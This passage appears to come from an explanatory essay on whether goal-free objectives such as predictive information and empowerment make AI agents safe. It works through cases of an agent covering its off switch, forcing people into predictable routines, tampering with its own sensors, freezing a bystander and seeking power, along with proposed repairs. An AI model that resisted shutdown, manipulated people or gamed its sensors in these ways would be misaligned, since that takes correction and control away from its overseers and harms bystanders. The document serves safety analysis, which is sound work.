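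The amounts of energy are also tiny, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Fiderer and colleagues mention that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, operate within a factor of ten of a related limit, so amounts this small could matter for agents of that size. A robot's motors use so much more energy that this limit would not noticeably affect its battery life.

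## What this means for goal-free objectives as safe drives

An objective that names no task may seem safer than one that does. A reward has to express what the designer wants in numbers, and the agent may find a way to collect it without doing the job. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent that earned more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent that maximizes predictive information (PI) or empowerment has no task to misread, and it would gain nothing from the bucket because a view that never changes is worth zero bits under both measures. Both objectives also usually favour a working body in responsive surroundings over a broken body.

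### Empowerment in place of the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, worked this idea out for robots that live alongside people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani doubt that a robot could apply a word like "harm" when human lawyers argue over its meaning. They propose three quantities instead, each a channel capacity that the robot's own behaviour should keep high:

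- The robot's empowerment, from its motors to its sensors, stands in for self-protection.
- The person's empowerment, from the person's actions to the person's senses, stands in for the ban on harm.
- Transfer empowerment, from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, stands in for obedience, because it keeps the robot where the person can influence it.

In one simulation, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but could not damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam so the person could pass, although nobody had given the robot instructions about lasers. The effect appeared only when the person was close enough to use the gap.

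Salge and Polani propose this as a background heuristic for a robot that also has a job, not as a complete ethics. They suggest that other intrinsic motivations might serve in a similar way, and they list PI as one. But two of their three quantities concern the person, so their proposal barely supports the idea that a robot is safe if it maximizes only its own empowerment, let alone its own PI.

### The off switch

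A robot that is switched off has no empowerment, for the same reason that a robot in a pit has none. The drive that steers a robot away from traps therefore also steers it away from being switched off.

Suppose a robot has four actions, each with a distinguishable result, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A person nearby has a 10% chance of switching it off at the next step and will otherwise leave for good. If the robot waits, its expected empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. If it uses the step to cover the switch, it keeps 2 bits. A robot following the greedy rule therefore covers the switch, even though it has no hostility to the person and no task to finish.

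Salge and Polani's simulations contain a milder case. A safety mechanism stopped their robot whenever it came too close to a person, so its empowerment was zero within that distance and lower just outside it. A robot that only maximized empowerment would keep away from people. They also describe a computer-game companion that avoided standing in front of the human player, who could shoot it. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including the fatal one. The designers reduced the problem by adding a "trust" assumption, that the player would never choose an action that left the companion with no empowerment. This works as long as the assumption is roughly true. It would be false for an off switch, which is there for people to press, and an agent that learned a better model of people would discover this.

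The same robot would favor having an off switch that only it could press, because being off would add a fifth distinguishable result and raise its empowerment to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, though it would never use the switch.

An agent that maximizes PI may be indifferent to being switched off. If the designer averages PI over the time the agent is running, shutdown doesn't lower its score. If the designer sums PI over the agent's lifetime instead, shutdown does lower the score, which gives the agent a reason to resist. But maximizing PI also gives it no reason to protect motors that don't affect its sensor readings, or to avoid breaking other things. The simulated humanoid of Martius and colleagues sensed only its joint angles, so knocking someone over would have registered as a brief disturbance in a few joints.

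### Other people's options

When computed for the robot alone, neither measure accounts for what other people can do. For example, a robot's camera might show which of four rooms in a house a person is in. If the person picks a room at random each minute, one reading doesn't help predict the next, and the robot's PI is zero. If the robot locks doors so that the person has to walk through the rooms in a fixed order, its PI rises to 2 bits, so a robot that maximizes PI has a reason to force people into a predictable routine. Locking the person in one room would bring its PI back to zero.

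An empowerment maximizer in the same house would act to get the keys. If it can decide which room the person goes to, it has 2 bits of empowerment even if it never uses them. Salge and Polani note that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. In their simulation, the robot's empowerment began to drop at the same distance from the person at which the person gained influence over the robot.

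They also found that empowerment drives a robot away from people it can't predict, because they make the results of its actions less certain. Empowerment falls whether a person is truly erratic or the robot just has a poor model of them, so a newly trained robot may avoid everyone. A more capable agent could also raise its empowerment by making people predictable.

Maximizing a person's empowerment instead of the robot's moves the problem to anyone the objective leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated user in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated bystander had their own goals in the same grid. The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment (the influence a person actually has) over three steps. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower over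 a whole episode than with an assistant that acted at random. For each type of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
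| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Nothing in the training rewarded harm. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal. In another, the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

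Yang and colleagues suspect that the empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because of how the user's empowerment was calculated. The calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant did not treat that movement as interference. The grids are small and the simulated people never adapt to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence about real homes or offices. They are good evidence, though, that empowering one person can harm others, and that the harm depends on both the objective and the layout.

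### Changes that the sensors miss

An agent's sensors determine which losses can affect its score. Salge and Polani write that the score of an agent with only position sensors will depend only on mobility, while the score of one with a camera may also depend on which views it can reach. Whoever models a person's senses likewise decides which of that person's abilities a robot will protect.

Suppose the agent on the open grid, which senses only its own position, has a valuable vase in the cell next to it. The vase lowers the agent's empowerment, as a pillar would, so the agent can raise its empowerment by smashing the vase. PI can be unaffected by similar damage. A robot that senses only its wheel speeds might destroy a flower bed by driving regular laps through it. If the soil is equally smooth before and after the flowers are gone, the robot's readings and its PI stay the same.

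An agent that maximizes PI gains nothing from the bucket, but it could tamper with its sensors in ways that do raise its PI. For example, it could build its own carousel by fixing a screen in front of its camera and playing a film of 1,024 different frames in a loop. Each frame determines the next, so the agent's PI is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits for as long as the film runs.

An empowerment maximizer would gain no empowerment from the film, because its actions don't affect the frames. It would prefer a screen that displays its last ten key presses. With five keys, ten presses can produce 5¹⁰ different pictures, or about 23.2 bits. On an open grid, ten moves with five actions lead to at most 221 cells, or 7.8 bits. The agent would therefore have more measured influence over its sensor in front of the screen than anywhere in the outside world. Both the film and the screen are worked examples that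 follow directly from the definitions, and no published robot appears to have behaved in either way.

### Local learners and long-range planners

An agent can't deliberately cover a switch or hang up a screen unless it foresees the benefit. None of the robots that have learned online to raise predictive information (PI) could foresee this. Their rule for time-local PI (TiPI) covers only two time steps and contains no representation of a switch. The risks from such a learner are physical and immediate, such as rolling off a table, and a foam wall is an adequate safeguard.

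A greedy empowerment maximizer looks further ahead, but only to its horizon. If it expects to be switched off after that, its score doesn't change, so it does nothing about it. If it will be off for the whole horizon, it scores zero even if someone will restart it later, so it can't distinguish a temporary shutdown from destruction. A short horizon also limits the good such a drive can do. Salge and Polani point out that a robot maximizing a person's empowerment might stop the person from falling into a pit, but would need a much longer horizon to accept a small restriction now for a large benefit years later. Lengthening the horizon would help with this, but more of the shutdowns the agent expects would then fall within the horizon and affect its score.

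The safety argument is therefore most convincing for agents too limited to exploit the objective. For a capable planner, the relevant results are theorems about what optimal agents tend to do.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents with ordinary rewards would do if they maximized those rewards perfectly. The world has finitely many states, and the agent's reward depends only on its current state. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave.

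Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate their counting argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four. If 99 outcomes required survival, death would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

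The general theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so only the pattern of states in which it finally settles matters. Suppose that one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, once some states have swapped names, and that neither set shares states with the remaining patterns. Any reward function can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to different states, and at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. So if the agent can settle permanently in at least two states other than shutdown, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. A related result holds for agents that discount the future, but it requires a closer match between the options that two actions open up.

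Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect from there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The average E runs over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can stay, or which it can leave for one other state and settle there, has 2/3. In the same two cases, empowerment is 0 and 1 bit.

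A reward-maximizing agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 instead of 2/3) is optimal for only a third of the reward functions, because the extra options lie on a detour. An empowerment maximizer with a long enough horizon would take the detour anyway, because its only objective is to have more options.

Thorstad raises several objections to using these theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. The claim that an agent would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it would disempower humanity, and an agent can value options without valuing them above everything else. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is also little help in predicting what an agent with known values will do. Turner and colleagues themselves stress that real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see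 the whole state of the world, and that their results do not prove that advanced AI will seek power.

Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a large closed set of states in which the agent can go from any state to any other but does nothing except count sheep. By the counting argument, most reward functions would send the agent there, so a designer could neutralize it by building a Dreamland. Replying that a sensible agent would see how alike those states are means giving up counting states as a guide to behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for the counting argument when the agent has ordinary goals. A maximizer of PI or empowerment, however, would go in, because its objective counts distinguishable readings regardless of what they mean. Dreamland might be a practical way to contain such an agent, as long as nobody tried to unplug it.

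### Why the theorems do not directly cover predictive information

Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the power-seeking theorems in this literature assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, each tied to a moment in time. PI is not such a sum. The robot on the ring spends a quarter of its time on each colour whether it always steps clockwise or moves at random, so any reward for being on a particular tile has the same average in both cases, but PI is much higher when the robot always steps clockwise.

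Rewarding steps between tiles would not fix this. A robot that circles clockwise for a long time has a one-step PI of 2 bits, and so does one that circles anticlockwise. Rewards that matched both values would also average 2 bits per step for a robot that circles clockwise for half of its record and anticlockwise for the other half. But that robot's one-step PI over the whole record is only about 1 bit, because each colour's two neighbours follow it equally often.

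It may be possible to close this gap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allows an outcome in the counting argument to be a whole trajectory. Tarsney's own analysis allows any utility function over final outcomes, and an outcome could include the agent's full history. He concludes that power is useful for most such goals, but that many choices can't be ranked by power without knowing the goal. The ranking becomes more informative for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. PI computed separately for each life would fit this framework as one such utility function, but PI pooled across lives would not. Pooled PI can favour sending a fifth of all runs into the glue, and no expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers such a gamble to both of its outcomes.

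A deeper obstacle to applying the theorems is that PI is one fixed objective. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided they are retargetable, meaning that changing their parameters can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. A rule that always picks the same outcome isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it. A pure PI maximizer has no table of rewards to rearrange, and renaming its readings doesn't change its score. If a designer adds PI to a task reward, as Zahedi and colleagues did for the cart-pole, the task reward can vary between agents and the theorems become relevant.

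A simpler argument does apply to PI. If one region lets the agent produce every stream of readings that another allows, ignoring how the readings are labelled, then the best PI available in the first region is at least as high as in the second. Shutdown allows only a constant stream, which has zero PI, and a running agent can usually produce a constant stream by standing still. A planner that scores each life by its long-run PI therefore never gains by being off, and gains by staying on wherever its readings can vary predictably. This result is much weaker than those for reward maximizers, because the planner may favour a region where it controls nothing.

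### What a planner would protect

An agent watching its film and maximizing its total predictive information over its lifetime would protect the camera, the screen and the power supply. People who might turn the agent off or take down the screen threaten this equipment.

Such an agent would probably put security ahead of a richer stream. Suppose the film provides 10 bits per step and the equipment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing for good at each step. The expected total is about 100,000 bits. Doubling the film's length adds 1 bit per step, which raises the total by 10%, while halving the risk of failure doubles the total. Each further halving doubles it again, so more protection always has some value to the agent.

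In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an empowerment maximizer may seek power as a direct result of its intrinsic drive, and not only as a means to reward. In their example, two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one allows many actions and the other few. A pure reward maximizer might enter either one, whereas an agent driven by empowerment prefers the region with more actions. They warn that agents with benign aims, such as an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity, may also seek power.

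Their mathematical argument concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. They add a penalty for the difference between Self-AIXI's predicted policy and the optimal one, and show that the negative of this penalty is part of a standard approximation to empowerment. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks to zero, which they interpret as maximizing empowerment.

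This result is weaker than the paper's title implies. When the penalty reaches zero, the paper's equation reduces to the information carried by the optimal policy's actions. This is effective empowerment, which may be far below the maximum over all the actions the agent could take. Reward still determines the optimal policy. The paper is also purely conceptual and assumes unlimited computation. The comparison of the two regions is more persuasive because it depends only on what empowerment measures. It does not apply to PI, since a PI maximizer would be indifferent between the regions if their streams offered equal PI.

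### Repairs

Changing PI to count only the effects of the agent's actions would make the film and the carousel worth nothing. But if the measure also counts unused options, it becomes one-step empowerment, which again gives the agent a reason to cover the off switch. The screen that records key presses also keeps its full value, because the agent's actions cause the pictures on it.

Another option is to keep PI and add empowerment with some weight w. The carousel scores 3 bits and the free room scores up to 2 + 2w, so the agent chooses the room if w is above 0.5. If the alternative is a permanent film worth 10 bits, w must exceed 4. The designer would therefore have to know the highest PI any trap offers before choosing w, and a weight large enough for every trap would effectively make the agent an empowerment maximizer.

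Adding the person's empowerment is more promising because the score then includes someone else's options. Salge and Polani discuss how to weigh it against the robot's own empowerment. If the person's had strict priority, the robot's own would almost never affect its choice, because some tiny gain for the person is nearly always available. With a weighted sum, the game companion first saved itself, let the player take minor damage and then dealt with the attackers, which may well have been in the player's interest. Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would solve the weighting problem, since a robot must keep itself working to protect people in future. The same reasoning could justify resisting a person who wants to switch the robot off.

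Transfer empowerment works against this. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, it was slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the distance where the person could stop the robot by stepping closer. A robot that maximized it would stay close enough for the person to stop it. But the robot would still have an incentive not to be stopped, because a stopped robot no longer responds to what the person does.

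Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint score raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The joint score also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space. PI would be a poor substitute for empowerment in this sum, because a robot could maximize people's PI by putting them on a carousel.

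A designer could also subtract a penalty for states that the agent can no longer reach but could have reached if it had done nothing. Going through the one-way door would then incur a penalty for losing every cell of the hall, and boarding the carousel would incur one for losing the free room. With a large enough penalty, even a PI maximizer would stay out of traps that it can foresee. The penalty might also protect an off switch, but only from tampering that the agent can't undo. If the agent covers the switch with removable tape, the off state is still reachable, so the penalty doesn't apply.

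Such a penalty needs a model of the world, so the robot can no longer rely on its own readings alone. The model also has to include the things worth preserving, or the penalty won't protect the vase. Yang and colleagues add that reachability doesn't depend on who is in control. If the robot escorts a person between the four rooms of the house, the person can still reach every room, so the penalty is zero even though the person can no longer decide when to go.
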